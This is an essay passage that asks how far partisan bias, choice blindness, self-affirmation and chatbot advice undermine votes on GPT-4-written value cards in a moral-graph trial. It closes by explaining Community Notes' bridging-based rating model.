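False consensus could make the vote misleading. If she pictures a mentor as somebody who helps the girl reach her own decision, the new card only adds a companion to the value she already held. Her yes would then be weak evidence, as it was for the teacher who already relied on curiosity.

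An observer usually can't tell which Democrats read the card this way. Suppose half of them do, and say yes with probability 0.95 if mentors are wiser and 0.8 if they aren't. The other half understand the card as its author did, and say yes with probability 0.6 if mentors are wiser and 0.2 if they aren't. A yes from a randomly chosen Democrat then has a likelihood ratio of 1.55, and raises the probability that the mentors card is wiser from 0.5 to about 0.61. If every Democrat had understood the card as its author did, a yes would have raised it to 0.75. If the card isn't wiser, four out of five yes votes come from people who approved of their own value.

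To help tell the two groups apart, the researchers could also ask her whether a chatbot that follows the mentors card should suggest that the girl talk to her pastor, and ask the Republican who wrote the card the same question. If he says yes and she says no, she has endorsed a different value from the one he described.

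## Experiments on judging someone else's change of values

The trial gave each participant a story about a stranger and asked what a change of values had done for that person. Psychologists have set people a similar task in research on the "true self", the part of a person that observers regard as who she really is. *The True Self*, by Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, uses Ebenezer Scrooge as an example. Readers tend to feel that the generous man at the end of *A Christmas Carol* has discovered his real nature, though he was a miser for most of his life. The experiments suggest that this is largely because readers like the generous man better.

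### Changes that almost everyone approves of

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) ran three studies on how people judge changes in another person's values. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two with 803 Americans. The originals had 130 and 201 participants.

In the first study, each participant read descriptions of 12 people who had changed, all presented as different from the participant in almost every way. Four had changed for the better, four for the worse, and four in some neutral respect, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. The moral changes included overcoming alcoholism, becoming a good parent and starting to treat ethnic minorities decently. Half the participants read one version of each moral change, and the other half read its reverse. Participants then chose whether the person's true self, the person's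 "surface self" (things learned from society or others) or neither had caused the change.

In the replication, 65% of participants attributed the change to the person's true self when someone overcame alcoholism, and 35% did when someone became an alcoholic. For a police officer, 79% did so when the change was for the better and 50% when it was for the worse. Participants also rated how true to themselves the people were after changing, with averages on a nine-point scale of 6.8 for good changes, 5.7 for neutral ones and 5.2 for bad ones. The effects were smaller than in the 2014 study, which had a small sample, but still large by the standards of social psychology.

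People tend to see others' true selves as good, but not always. Participants attributed a boss's change for the worse to the true self more often (59%) than a boss's change for the better (44%), perhaps because a boss has obvious reasons to pretend to be kind. They also attributed slightly more than half of all the bad changes to the true self.

Lee and Feldman added a question about how morally good or bad each change was. On a scale from −100 to 100, every good change averaged between 67 and 84, and every bad change between −84 and −51. Americans broadly agree about alcoholism and bad parenting, so these items can't show whether a judge is following her own values or values that everyone shares.

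### Changes that liberals and conservatives see differently

In the second study, four changes were in a conservative direction: from homosexuality to heterosexuality, from atheism to religion, from being unpatriotic to being patriotic, and from promiscuity to monogamy. The other four were in a liberal direction: from denying global warming to supporting the environment, from sexism to egalitarianism, from greed to generosity, and from vandalising abortion clinics to leaving them alone. Participants rated how much they agreed that something deep within the person had always been calling them to the new way of life, and that this true self had then emerged.

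Lee and Feldman obtained these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 9:

| Raters | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 160 independents | 5.75 | 5.64 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Liberals and conservatives both saw more of a person's true self in changes towards their own politics. When Lee and Feldman divided participants into finer political categories, the average rating of the conservative changes fell at every step, from 7.03 among the extremely conservative to 4.34 among the extremely liberal.

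By the researchers' measure, the difference between the two sides accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings in the 2014 study and about 35% in the replication. Replications seldom find larger effects than the originals. The effect may have been larger partly because the original made everyone choose between "liberal" and "conservative", which put people with mixed views into one of the two camps, whereas Lee and Feldman also offered "independent" and "other". American politics may also have become more divided in the eight years between the studies.

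These results come close to a test of impartial judgment because they show how people with different values rate the same change. If the ratings in each group follow a normal curve, and anyone who averaged above the midpoint of 5 counts as agreeing, then about 89% of conservatives and 47% of liberals would agree about the conservative changes, a gap of 42 percentage points. For the liberal changes, the figures would be 79% of liberals and 67% of conservatives, a gap of 12 points. Liberals and conservatives differ in more than their values, so the gaps aren't a pure measure of partiality, but impartial raters would be unlikely to produce a gap of 42 points.

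Psychologists cite this study as evidence that people judge others' changes by their own politics, but someone who counted pairs could report many instances of cross-party agreement in the same data. A search like the one the Meaning Alignment Institute ran on the trial's votes would find more than 30,000 pairs of one liberal and one conservative who agreed about the conservative changes.

The trial's rules for drawing arrows were stricter than that search. Conservative changes like these would probably have failed the 10% limit on opposition, since about half of the liberals gave average ratings below the midpoint. Almost every candidate arrow in the trial survived, which suggests that the trial's transitions were much less contentious.

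### Which side looks more partial

The gap was much smaller for the liberal changes, probably because most conservatives also think well of generosity and equal treatment, and few people of any politics favour vandalising clinics. A conservative can approve of somebody becoming generous without setting aside any of her own beliefs. When Lee and Feldman asked how liberal or conservative each change was, participants rated generosity the least liberal of the four.

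In the replication, conservatives rated the liberal changes only 0.18 points lower than independents did, and the conservative changes about one point higher. Liberals rated the conservative changes 0.75 points lower. From these figures alone, one might conclude that conservatives are fairer to changes they don't favour.

Cullen found the opposite with a simpler story in *When do circumstances excuse?* (2018). Sam grows up in a politically conservative or liberal family and votes either like his parents or the other way. When Sam had voted against his family, participants rated the explanation that he did so because of his most cherished values. Conservatives rated this explanation 1.2 points lower than liberals did if Sam had turned liberal, but the two groups' ratings differed by only 0.02 points if he had turned conservative.

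Cullen suggests that the liberals' ratings of the conservative Sam may only look impartial, citing evidence that conservatives place more weight than liberals on loyalty and respect for authority. On this account, a conservative faults a son who turns liberal both for his views and for defying his parents. A liberal may dislike the conservative Sam's views but admire him for thinking for himself, and the two reactions could cancel out.

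In the moral graph, Republicans and Democrats could approve of a transition at exactly the same rate even if party affected their judgments, because a story can appeal to each party for a different reason. Republicans may like the move from "Religious Adherence" to "Faith-anchored personal growth" because the user keeps her faith, and Democrats because she gains room for her conscience. These biases could cancel out, so equal approval rates wouldn't show that party made no difference.

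### Stories that give a reason for the change

Most of the changes in Newman and colleagues' second study are unexplained. For example, a person who was an atheist is now religious. Some participants in the replication found such abrupt changes confusing. The trial's stories, by contrast, described what the narrator had learned, and a good enough reason might persuade people who would otherwise judge by their politics.

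In one of Cullen's experiments, all participants read the same story about Jane, who comes from a Christian family. After her parents divorce, her mother pushes her out of home. She makes friends at the local mosque, admires their uprightness, finds moral clarity in Islamic texts and converts. The story includes both a reason of her own for converting and an outside cause, her family's collapse. Among the 183 participants who passed the comprehension checks, those with warmer attitudes to Muslims were more likely to think the conversion reflected her true self (a correlation of 0.40), and those with colder attitudes were more likely to attribute it to her circumstances (0.48).

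People also seem to treat luck differently depending on whether they like the result. Cullen had people read about Tom, an American born in the early 1800s who either owned slaves or helped slaves escape. Some also read that this was due to chance, because a family from the other part of the country had adopted him as a baby. Learning of the adoption made owning slaves seem about 0.7 standard deviations less expressive of who Tom really was, but it made almost no difference when he had helped slaves escape.

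In the trial's homework story, the narrator discovers curiosity through a chat with a friend about astronomy. A reader who already prefers curiosity may see that evening as the moment the narrator found what had always mattered. A reader who prefers discipline could say the narrator was tired and had met an entertaining friend. The story supports both readings, so a reader's answer may depend on which value she already preferred.

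### What the person "really" wanted

"True self" and "wiser" are different ideas, but the trial's definition of "wiser" brings them closer together, because a new value can count as wiser by clarifying what mattered about the old one. A rater therefore has to decide what the person who held the old value really cared about, and research on the true self suggests that people base such judgments partly on their own morals.

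*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) describes the third study from the original paper, about men in conflict with themselves. One man feels a strong distaste for gay people but concludes on reflection that homosexuality is acceptable. Another wants to sleep with men but concludes on reflection that it is wrong. Liberals tended to see the first man's belief as part of his true self but not the second man's, and conservatives did the reverse. If everyone had applied the rule that reflection reveals the true self, or the rule that strong feeling does, liberals and conservatives would have given the same answers.

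In the second example, from a 2009 study by Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder, a man called Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes acts on a pull towards discrimination and regrets it. People tended to deny that he valued discrimination. In the reversed story, Jim believes in discrimination and regrets acting on a pull towards equality, and people tended to say that he valued equality. Jim disowns the pull in both stories, so people were in effect deciding what he valued by which of his two sides they thought was good.

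Strohminger and colleagues report that people generally see positive changes in a person as discoveries of something already there. The trial's stories also described changes this way, with GPT-4 presenting each new value as a better understanding of what the old one was for. Readers who like the new value would probably have seen the change as a discovery anyway, so the story may add little to what they think. Readers who prefer the old value would dispute the claim of discovery more than any other part of the story. A father who relies on discipline might accept that he wants his son to achieve something, and still reject GPT-4's suggestion that curiosity was what he had really meant.

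### Why following one's own values need not be a mistake

A commentator in Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* argues that people who attribute their own morality to someone else's true self may be making the most rational guess, because they seldom know much about a stranger's deeper moral sense and their own is the best guide they have. Robyn Dawes similarly defended false consensus by treating one's own choice as a sample from the population.

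Another, simpler defence is that anyone who thinks sexism is wrong must, to be consistent, think that a man who gives it up has improved. She can judge the change only by her own view of what is good, so it would be odd to call her biased for applying it.

On this defence the rater is reasonable, but her vote is less useful for learning which value is wiser. If she would approve of any story that ends in equality, her approval shows that she believes in equality, which the researchers could have learned by asking her. When she says "this person became wiser", she is restating her agreement with the new value. On this account, raters shouldn't vote for a change away from their own value, so each vote of that kind needs an explanation.

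Yet such votes look common in the replication. By the estimate above, nearly half of the liberals and two-thirds of the conservatives agreed that a true self had emerged in changes towards the other side's politics. Many of them probably weren't departing from their own values, because a party label is a crude measure of what a person values. For example, a liberal may be religious, and a conservative may care about the climate. Cullen avoided some of this problem in the study of Jane by measuring attitudes to Muslims directly. The same doubt applies to the trial's search for cross-party agreement.

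The true-self account explains less well why people who firmly hold the old value still approve of the change. They might have seen something in the story that they hadn't considered, or they might simply have been swayed by it. The experiments on the true self can't distinguish these possibilities, because the researchers didn't ask participants about their values both before and after they read about each change.

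### Expecting others to come round

People's own values also affect which changes they expect. In 2017, Todd Rogers, Don Moore and Michael Norton described a "belief in a favorable future," in which people with many kinds of views, including political ones, expect others to come to share those views over time. This belief concerns how other people's views will change, unlike the false consensus effect, which concerns how many people agree with us today.

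A reader with this belief will find a story more natural when it ends with the view she already holds. A Democrat who assumes that believers rely more on their own conscience as they grow older will see the move to faith-anchored growth as what normally happens. A Republican might expect people to return to their church as they mature, as the participant behind Religious Adherence said she had. If these expectations drove the votes, the two parties should often have disagreed about which way an arrow pointed. They seldom did, which suggests either that the expectations had little influence or that the trial's stories rarely involved views that the parties expect to change in opposite directions.

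### When people agree with the new view but not with the change

People can approve of a value and still think less of someone who adopts it. In 2017, Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt reported 15 studies, with more than 5,500 participants in total, on leaders who change their minds. Participants judged leaders who abandoned a position they had defended on moral grounds to be more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support than leaders who abandoned one they had defended on practical grounds. This reaction was strongest among people who disagreed with the new position, but it persisted among those who fully endorsed it.

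So agreeing with someone's new values doesn't guarantee that people will judge them kindly, and approval doesn't depend only on the judge's own values. People seem to treat a leader's moral position as a commitment to others that the leader shouldn't break. The narrators in the trial were private people who had made no such commitment. They had no followers and had told nobody to live by discipline, so readers had little reason to hold the change itself against them.

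The trial's narrator was a private person, which probably made people more willing to approve of the change than they would be if a public figure had made it. If a senator who had campaigned on Christian teaching announced that the individual's conscience should come first, many voters who thought the new view wiser might still refuse to say that the senator had become wiser. For choosing what a chatbot should value, a private narrator is better, because that question is about the values and nobody's reputation is involved.

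### How far the comparison carries

The political changes in the true-self studies involved specific conclusions, such as becoming religious or no longer being gay. The trial's chatbot had removed most conclusions of that kind from the cards. People's own values should affect their judgments less when the values they are judging are less contested. In the replication, the gap between liberals and conservatives was far smaller for the liberal changes, several of which conservatives could also welcome. Most of the trial's transitions probably resemble those changes.

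The difference between the two questions, however, suggests that raters' morals could matter more here. Whether a change came from someone's true self sounds like a psychological question, which a person could answer without approving of the change. In the replication, people rated neutral switches, such as a change of computer, as truer to the person than changes for the worse, though nobody would call a new computer a gain in wisdom. If raters' morals affect their answers even to this question, they should affect answers about wisdom at least as much, because calling someone wiser is openly a value judgment. On a story about religion and conscience, where the cards still hint at their politics, the influence could therefore be larger than in the true-self studies.

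The comparison applies best to the abortion cards and least well to the homework cards, where neither discipline nor curiosity clearly belongs to one party. Even there, a parent's own card could affect her vote, as politics affected the ratings in these studies. This can be checked using the trial's records of who wrote which card. A gap of 12 percentage points, like the one for the liberal changes, would be easy to see across all of the trial's votes, but not in the votes on a single arrow.

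## Experiments in which people accept a view opposed to their own

The father who relies on discipline might call curiosity wiser because of the story. That would be insight if the story showed him something true about the two values. Psychologists have also got people to accept opposing views by other methods, some of which involve no argument. They have secretly changed people's survey answers, had them write about something they value, and told them what a chatbot or a crowd thinks.

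### People who defend answers they never gave

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated general principles and half rated current issues, such as whether the government should be free to monitor email to fight terrorism. Some of the statements were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued to the survey, which was on a clipboard. When participants folded the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and uncovered the opposite wording. Someone who had agreed that the government should not monitor email now seemed to have agreed that it should. The researchers then asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, including two that the researchers had reversed.

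Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. By their unanimous judgment, 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their own view at least once. People noticed more reversals when they had strong opinions on the issue, but 31% went uncorrected even when the original answer was at the end of the scale. People who described their moral convictions as strong in general noticed no more reversals than others.

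The same group tried the trick on voters shortly before the 2010 Swedish general election. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, gave people a survey of 12 issues that divided the left and right coalitions. For 113 participants, the experimenter secretly swapped in answers that favoured the other side, changing 6.8 answers on average. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. The experimenter then added up the answers, and 92% of participants accepted a total that contradicted their original position.

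When the researchers asked again how people would vote, 10% had moved from firm support for one coalition to firm support for the other. Another 19% had gone from decided to undecided, and 6% from undecided to decided. Hall and colleagues report that 48% were open to changing sides, but that includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. Without them, the figure is about 35%.

The effect on votes may not generalize. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) repeated the study before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. In face-to-face interviews, 56 participants missed 60% of the reversals, but none of those who had backed a candidate changed their mind. Online, 3,106 participants missed 55%. About 5% of those whose answers were altered changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of those whose answers were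 not, a difference that could be due to chance.

Rieznik and colleagues also found that people were less confident in altered answers than in untouched ones, even when they didn't ask to change them, so some participants who accept a false answer may sense that it doesn't quite match their views. Many participants also had reasons for their vote that the survey didn't cover, such as a strong dislike of the other party, so they could accept a few altered answers without having to vote differently.

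In *Depolarizing American voters*, false feedback on Americans' survey answers could make them see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least for a moment. The paper concludes that Democrats and Republicans were equally susceptible. If so, the two groups could approve of the same transitions in the moral graph at similar rates without either having judged the values well.

### How long the new view lasts

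*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people keep a view they accepted by mistake. In the first experiment, 140 people rated 12 political statements on a tablet, and the software moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only read out the position on the screen, and the other half also explained why they held it. Participants could correct any answer, and they let 52% of the reversals stand.

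A few minutes later, participants rated the same statements on paper. For the reversals they had accepted, 73% of the new ratings were on the false side. A week later 41% still were, compared with 12% for answers that the software had left alone. A second experiment with 232 people gave nearly the same result. Participants accepted half the reversals, and a week later 47% of the ratings for those were on the false side, compared with 17% for untouched answers.

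Giving reasons made the change larger. Across both experiments, people who accepted a false answer and only read it out moved about 17 points further on the 100-point scale than people who corrected theirs. Explaining the false answer as well added about 10 points to that difference. The experimenter offered no arguments and stayed out of the discussion, so the participants had in effect persuaded themselves.

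The 41% and 47% are too high as estimates of the trick's effect, because people mostly accepted reversals of answers they had been less sure of. A fairer comparison includes every reversed answer, corrected or not, because the software chose at random which answers to reverse. By that measure, the lasting shift was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second, which is still a lot for a trick that involved no arguments. The result also shows that an endorsement can last a week without being based on any insight.

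### Accepting a card that a chatbot wrote

If people can defend the opposite of what they said a few minutes earlier, a participant's acceptance of the card GPT-4 wrote for her is weak evidence that the card describes her value.

People can also miss swaps in text they are evaluating for an AI company. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recruited 50 people on Prolific, the site the trial used, to choose the better of two chatbot answers and then justify the choice. After a fifth of the choices, the next page showed the answer they had rejected as though they had picked it. Participants let 91% of these swaps pass. In Wu's analysis, 40% of participants showed some sign of noticing, and some described the swap afterwards though they had never objected. Some people who seemed to accept a swap had therefore noticed it and said nothing. The task was clerical and gave them little reason to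 speak up, whereas a person reading about her own faith should care more.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 people in the UK write a paragraph on each of three political issues. A chatbot then wrote its own version from the person's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the researchers asked the person to edit it until it reflected their opinion. People edited only 23% of these paragraphs, mostly in small ways, and preferred the chatbot's version to their own 63% of the time. In about half of those cases, they said it expressed their opinion better.

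Other people read the paragraphs and rated the writers on scales from 0 to 100. The chatbot's version made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident than the other version did, and also friendlier and more hopeful. Writers said they would dislike seeming more extreme, but warning a new group of writers about such changes had no reliable effect on how often they edited the chatbot's text or preferred it.

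These results don't prove that the writers were wrong, because a chatbot may find words for something a person has struggled to say, as the trial's interview aimed to do. But some cards did differ from what people had said. For example, the participant behind "Religious Adherence" accepted her card although it left out her restriction to fellow Christians.

If 95% of participants would accept an accurate card and half would accept one that said the opposite of what they believed, acceptance would have a likelihood ratio of 1.9 in favour of the accurate card over the reversed one. For a card that was only slightly wrong, the ratio would be closer to 1, because fewer people would object. Those who voted against such a card could easily be objecting to GPT-4's wording.

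Röttger and colleagues also found that paragraphs written with a chatbot's help varied less than paragraphs people wrote alone on 22 of the 29 qualities that readers judged. GPT-4 wrote every card in the trial, so a conservative's card and a liberal's card may have sounded more similar than the two people would have in conversation. This could explain some of the agreement between the parties.

Researchers could test how well accepting a card reflects a participant's own values by showing some people a card from someone else's interview on the same question and telling them it was their own. If 80% accepted it, the cards would be weak evidence of what individuals value. They could still be useful as a list of values that many people find appealing.

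### Writing about one's own values first

The trial's interview may also have changed how people voted through self-affirmation. According to this theory, which Claude Steele proposed in 1988, people resist opposing evidence partly because accepting it would threaten their sense of being good and capable. If they first reflect on another source of self-respect, they can be more open to it.

Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000), in *When beliefs yield*, tested whether people with firm views on subjects such as capital punishment and abortion would accept opposing evidence. Some participants were first affirmed, either by reflecting on a value such as friendship or by receiving praise for a skill they prized. They were more open to the opposing evidence than the other participants, who resisted it and accepted evidence for their own side at face value.

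Cohen, Sherman and colleagues (2007), in *Bridging the Partisan Divide*, found that the effect of affirming a value depended on the setting. In a pilot study, Americans who ranged from very patriotic to openly unpatriotic read a report that criticised US foreign policy after the attacks of September 11. Half had first written about living up to an important value and half about failing to. The experimenter wore either a small flag pin, to bring national identity to mind, or a white lab coat, to suggest a study of rational judgment. Patriots rated the report lower than unpatriotic people did, and this difference vanished only among people who had written about living up to a value and met the experimenter with the flag pin.

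In the two later studies, pro-choice students negotiated over abortion law, 35 in one study and 39 in the other. Students who had affirmed a value were more willing to compromise than the others when the researchers had stressed the students' convictions, but less flexible when the researchers had stressed compromise.

The interview in the trial resembles the affirmation exercise, since the chatbot could ask people when they had lived by something good. But the psychologists' participants wrote about a value unrelated to the political question, while the trial's participants discussed the value that might later be rated below another. A woman who has just described how her faith matured may feel more secure, or more attached to that faith. The trial's question about which person had become wiser is also closer to the lab-coat condition than to the flag-pin condition, and affirmation made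 no difference in the lab-coat condition. So even if the theory is right, it doesn't clearly predict that the interview would have made people more open to opposing views.

Later evidence suggests that the effect is weak in politics. *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior*, by Lyons, Farhart and colleagues, combined studies by eight research teams on topics that included climate change, immigration, conspiracy theories and hostility between parties. The studies had between 130 and about 3,800 participants each, and most were far larger than the abortion negotiations. The theory predicts that affirmation mainly affects people who feel threatened, so the researchers estimated how much more it changed those people than others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pooled estimate was −0.019, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.120 to 0.083.

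Lyons and colleagues had asked for unpublished studies. Researchers are more likely to leave a study unpublished if it found no effect, which also skews the published studies toward positive results. The teams also applied the idea to new outcomes and did not closely repeat the earlier experiments, so the abortion results could still hold. But those results came from experiments with 35 and 39 participants and needed repeating before anyone relied on them.

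If affirmation does make people more open, it could do so by reducing their bias or by loosening their attachment to their own view. In the pilot study, affirmed patriots and unpatriotic people gave the report similar ratings, which fits either explanation. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to vary the quality of the report. If affirmation reduces bias, it should raise readers' ratings of a well-argued report but not of a badly argued one, whereas if it makes them care less about their own side, it should raise their ratings of both.

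How much a father's yes can prove depends on how the interview changed him. If it made him less defensive, he might say yes with probability 0.8 if curiosity is wiser and 0.2 if it is not, and his yes would raise the probability that curiosity is wiser from 0.5 to 0.8. If it made him care less about discipline, his yes would raise that probability only to about 0.62, as it would for a father who had only half-believed in discipline from the start. There is some reason to fear the second result, because *Affirmed yet unaware* (2009) cites research in which affirmation made people think less carefully about the information they were given.

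### Reasoning about other people's problems

The trial's stories were about other people, which probably helped. In 2014 Igor Grossmann and Ethan Kross published experiments on what they called Solomon's paradox, after the biblical king who gave wise advice but managed his own life badly. They asked people in long-term relationships to imagine either that their own partner had been unfaithful or that a friend's partner had. People reasoned more wisely about the friend. They were more likely to admit the limits of what they knew, consider other points of view and look for a compromise. The gap disappeared when the researchers asked people to think about their own situation as an outsider would. The results were similar for younger and older adults.

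A father who would be defensive about his own methods may be able to see what went wrong for the exhausted narrator with the astronomy books. This possibility is the best reason in the psychological literature to think that the stories brought out good judgment as well as agreeable answers.

The support is indirect, however. Grossmann and Kross scored how people reasoned, not whether their conclusions were right. The trial recorded only a vote, so nobody can check whether the voter considered what the narrator had lost or how the change looked to his family. Participants in the infidelity experiment also had to think the problem through themselves, while GPT-4's stories already included the lesson. Finally, a reader who is distant from the narrator may still have a personal stake in the values, as when someone who has relied on discipline for twenty years reads a story in which discipline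 fails.

### What the crowd thinks

People are open to outside influence even when they judge a stranger's problem. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) used 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Each of 2,159 adults read two dilemmas, decided whether the writer was at fault and said how confident they were. Some participants then saw what share of Reddit users agreed with them, some saw how certain each side had sounded, and some saw both, all without seeing any arguments. A control group did an unrelated task instead. Everyone then judged the dilemma again.

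In the control group, 5.3% of judgments weakened, meaning that the person changed the verdict or became less confident in it. Among people who saw how opinion was divided, 15.9% of judgments weakened. The effect was mostly on those who learned they were in the minority, whose judgments weakened 27.3% of the time, compared with 7.9% for those in the majority. Seeing other people's views could also make participants more confident.

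When participants could see both how opinion was divided and how certain each side was, they were less likely to waver if their own side sounded confident. The opposing side's confidence had no clear effect. Chen and colleagues note that this pattern could help a minority keep a sound view or protect a mistaken one from correction.

The finding is mostly relevant to the trial's follow-up survey, where some of the 89% may have been yielding to the majority. But nearly three-quarters of the minority in Chen's experiment didn't weaken their judgment, so just learning that most people disagreed would be unlikely to produce a figure as high as 89%.

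### Moral advice from a chatbot

A transition story gives the reader a conclusion and reasons for it, but the reasons may matter less than one would hope. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* describes an experiment from May 2023 in which researchers asked 1,269 Americans whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five people. Each participant first read advice either to push or not to push. The advice came with or without an argument, and the researchers attributed it to either ChatGPT or an unnamed moral advisor.

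| Advice from | Reasons given? | Share who would push, if advised to | Share who would push, if advised not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice changed the share who would push by 43 to 59 percentage points, and the reasons made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest that a dilemma is uncomfortable and any advice offers a way out. People who followed ChatGPT's advice rated it as more plausible than people who followed the same advice from the advisor.

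Approving of a change from discipline to curiosity is less painful than deciding whom to kill, so the trial's readers had less need for an escape. They may also have had firmer opinions about homework than most people have about trolleys. But suppose the story's conclusion decided the vote for 45% of readers, which is near the bottom of the experiment's range, and the father was as likely as any other reader to be among them. His chance of saying yes would be 0.78 if curiosity is wiser and 0.56 if it is not. A yes would then raise the probability that curiosity is wiser from 0.5 to only 0.58.

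A conversation may sway people more than a single piece of advice. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. In one, a manager promoted a relative who did her job badly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, and four with one that kept to neutral subjects. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the person's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below.

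Both kinds of persuasion worked. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating of the acts that the chatbot had excused fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation, and was 6.8 at the follow-up. In the smaller group of 26 for whom the chatbot had also argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7. Ratings of the acts in the neutral conversations barely changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues interpret as a sign that people didn't notice the persuasion. This is weak evidence, because someone can notice an argument and still like the person making it.

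A more serious weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway when people give them a second time. The acts in the neutral conversations already had average ratings near the middle, so they would have shown little drift. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation, but having the chatbot push some people away from the middle would have been a simpler safeguard.

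If the result is right, a chatbot can move the same people's opinions in either direction within minutes, and the change can last. Their new opinions are then poor evidence about morality, since the chatbot's instructions decided the direction of the change. The shift towards strictness was larger than the shift towards leniency, but we can't tell from this whether the arguments for strictness were better, because the two shifts involved different acts with different starting ratings. A fair comparison would randomly assign the direction for each act.

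### Which causes make an endorsement informative

When people endorse a value opposed to their own, their endorsement is evidence that the value is wiser to the extent that whatever led them to say yes would have been less likely to do so if the value were not wiser. Noticing a good reason in the story meets this condition almost by definition. Distance from the problem meets it if distance makes people better at spotting what a change gained and lost, and the experiments on friends' relationships suggest that it does. Self-affirmation meets it only if it makes people less defensive while leaving them as critical of bad arguments as before, which nobody has shown for questions like the trial's.

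People who accept a value because they mistook a chatbot's card for their own fail the test, because they make the error before they compare any values. People who accept a value on a bare recommendation also fail, unless the adviser is good at telling wiser values from worse ones. GPT-4's stories always favoured the new value, so any ability it had to recognise wiser values had already been used in choosing the pairs, and a reader who goes along with the story adds no further judgment.

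Deferring to a majority may be sensible, but it adds no evidence beyond the votes that the newcomer is following.

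## Rating systems in use that separate agreement from quality

Platforms that collect public ratings face a practical version of the moral graph's problem, since a rater may approve of something because it is good or because it suits her side. X, formerly Twitter, has tried to separate the two since 2022 through its Community Notes programme. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. This is a form of bridging-based ranking, which ranks items by approval from people who usually disagree rather than by total approval.

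### Why X stopped counting votes

The programme began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, which at first selected notes if at least 84% of their ratings were favourable. According to MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022), Allen, Martel and Rand (2022) found that Democrats in the pilot rated 83.1% of other Democrats' notes helpful, but 43.3% of Republicans' notes. Republicans rated 87.1% of other Republicans' notes helpful, but 25.9% of Democrats' notes.

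Impartial raters would judge a note the same way regardless of their own party. In the pilot, Republicans approved of Democrats' notes at a rate 57 percentage points lower than Democrats did, and of Republicans' notes at a rate 44 points higher. If one party wrote better notes, both groups of raters should have preferred that party's notes. But contributors chose which notes to rate, so some of the gap may come from people seeking out weak notes from the other party.

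People can be partisan in choosing what to fact-check and still judge it accurately. Democrats and Republicans both fact-checked the other side's tweets more often than their own side's. Yet when professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 of the tweets that participants had flagged as misleading, at least one professional agreed with the participants on 86% of them.

### The model behind Community Notes

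Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that replaced the 84% rule. It predicts the rating that user u gives to note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

r̂(u,n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

- μ is the overall tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- i(u) is the rater's leniency, or how much more readily she calls notes helpful than other people do.
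- i(n) is the note's general helpfulness, after allowing for who rated it.
- f(u) and f(n) are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero, and negative if they are on opposite sides.

The software estimates all the terms from the ratings alone, without any information about the raters' politics, so people who judge the same notes alike end up with similar values of f(u). It chooses the estimates that minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large terms. The penalty is five times heavier on μ, i(u) and i(n) than on the viewpoints, so the model attributes a rating to viewpoint where it can, and a note gets a high i(n) only if people with varied viewpoints like it.

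Only i(n) counts towards a note's status in this model. The 2022 version rated a note helpful if its i(n) was at least 0.40 and not helpful if it was −0.08 or below. Notes in between needed more ratings.

Suppose 90% of one side and 30% of the other approve of value A, while 70% of each side approve of value B. If 70% of the voters come from the first side, A gets 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 30% = 72% of the pooled vote. B gets 70%, so A wins.

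To remove viewpoint, suppose that f(u) is +1 for voters on the first side and −1 for those on the second. Suppose also that everyone is equally lenient, that there are no penalties and that μ is 0.65. A then has a general helpfulness of −0.05 and a viewpoint of 0.30. The model predicts 0.65 − 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.90 for the first side and 0.65 − 0.05 − 0.30 = 0.30 for the second, which matches the votes. B has a general helpfulness of +0.05 and a viewpoint of 0. B now wins because the model attributes A's extra support on the first side to viewpoint.

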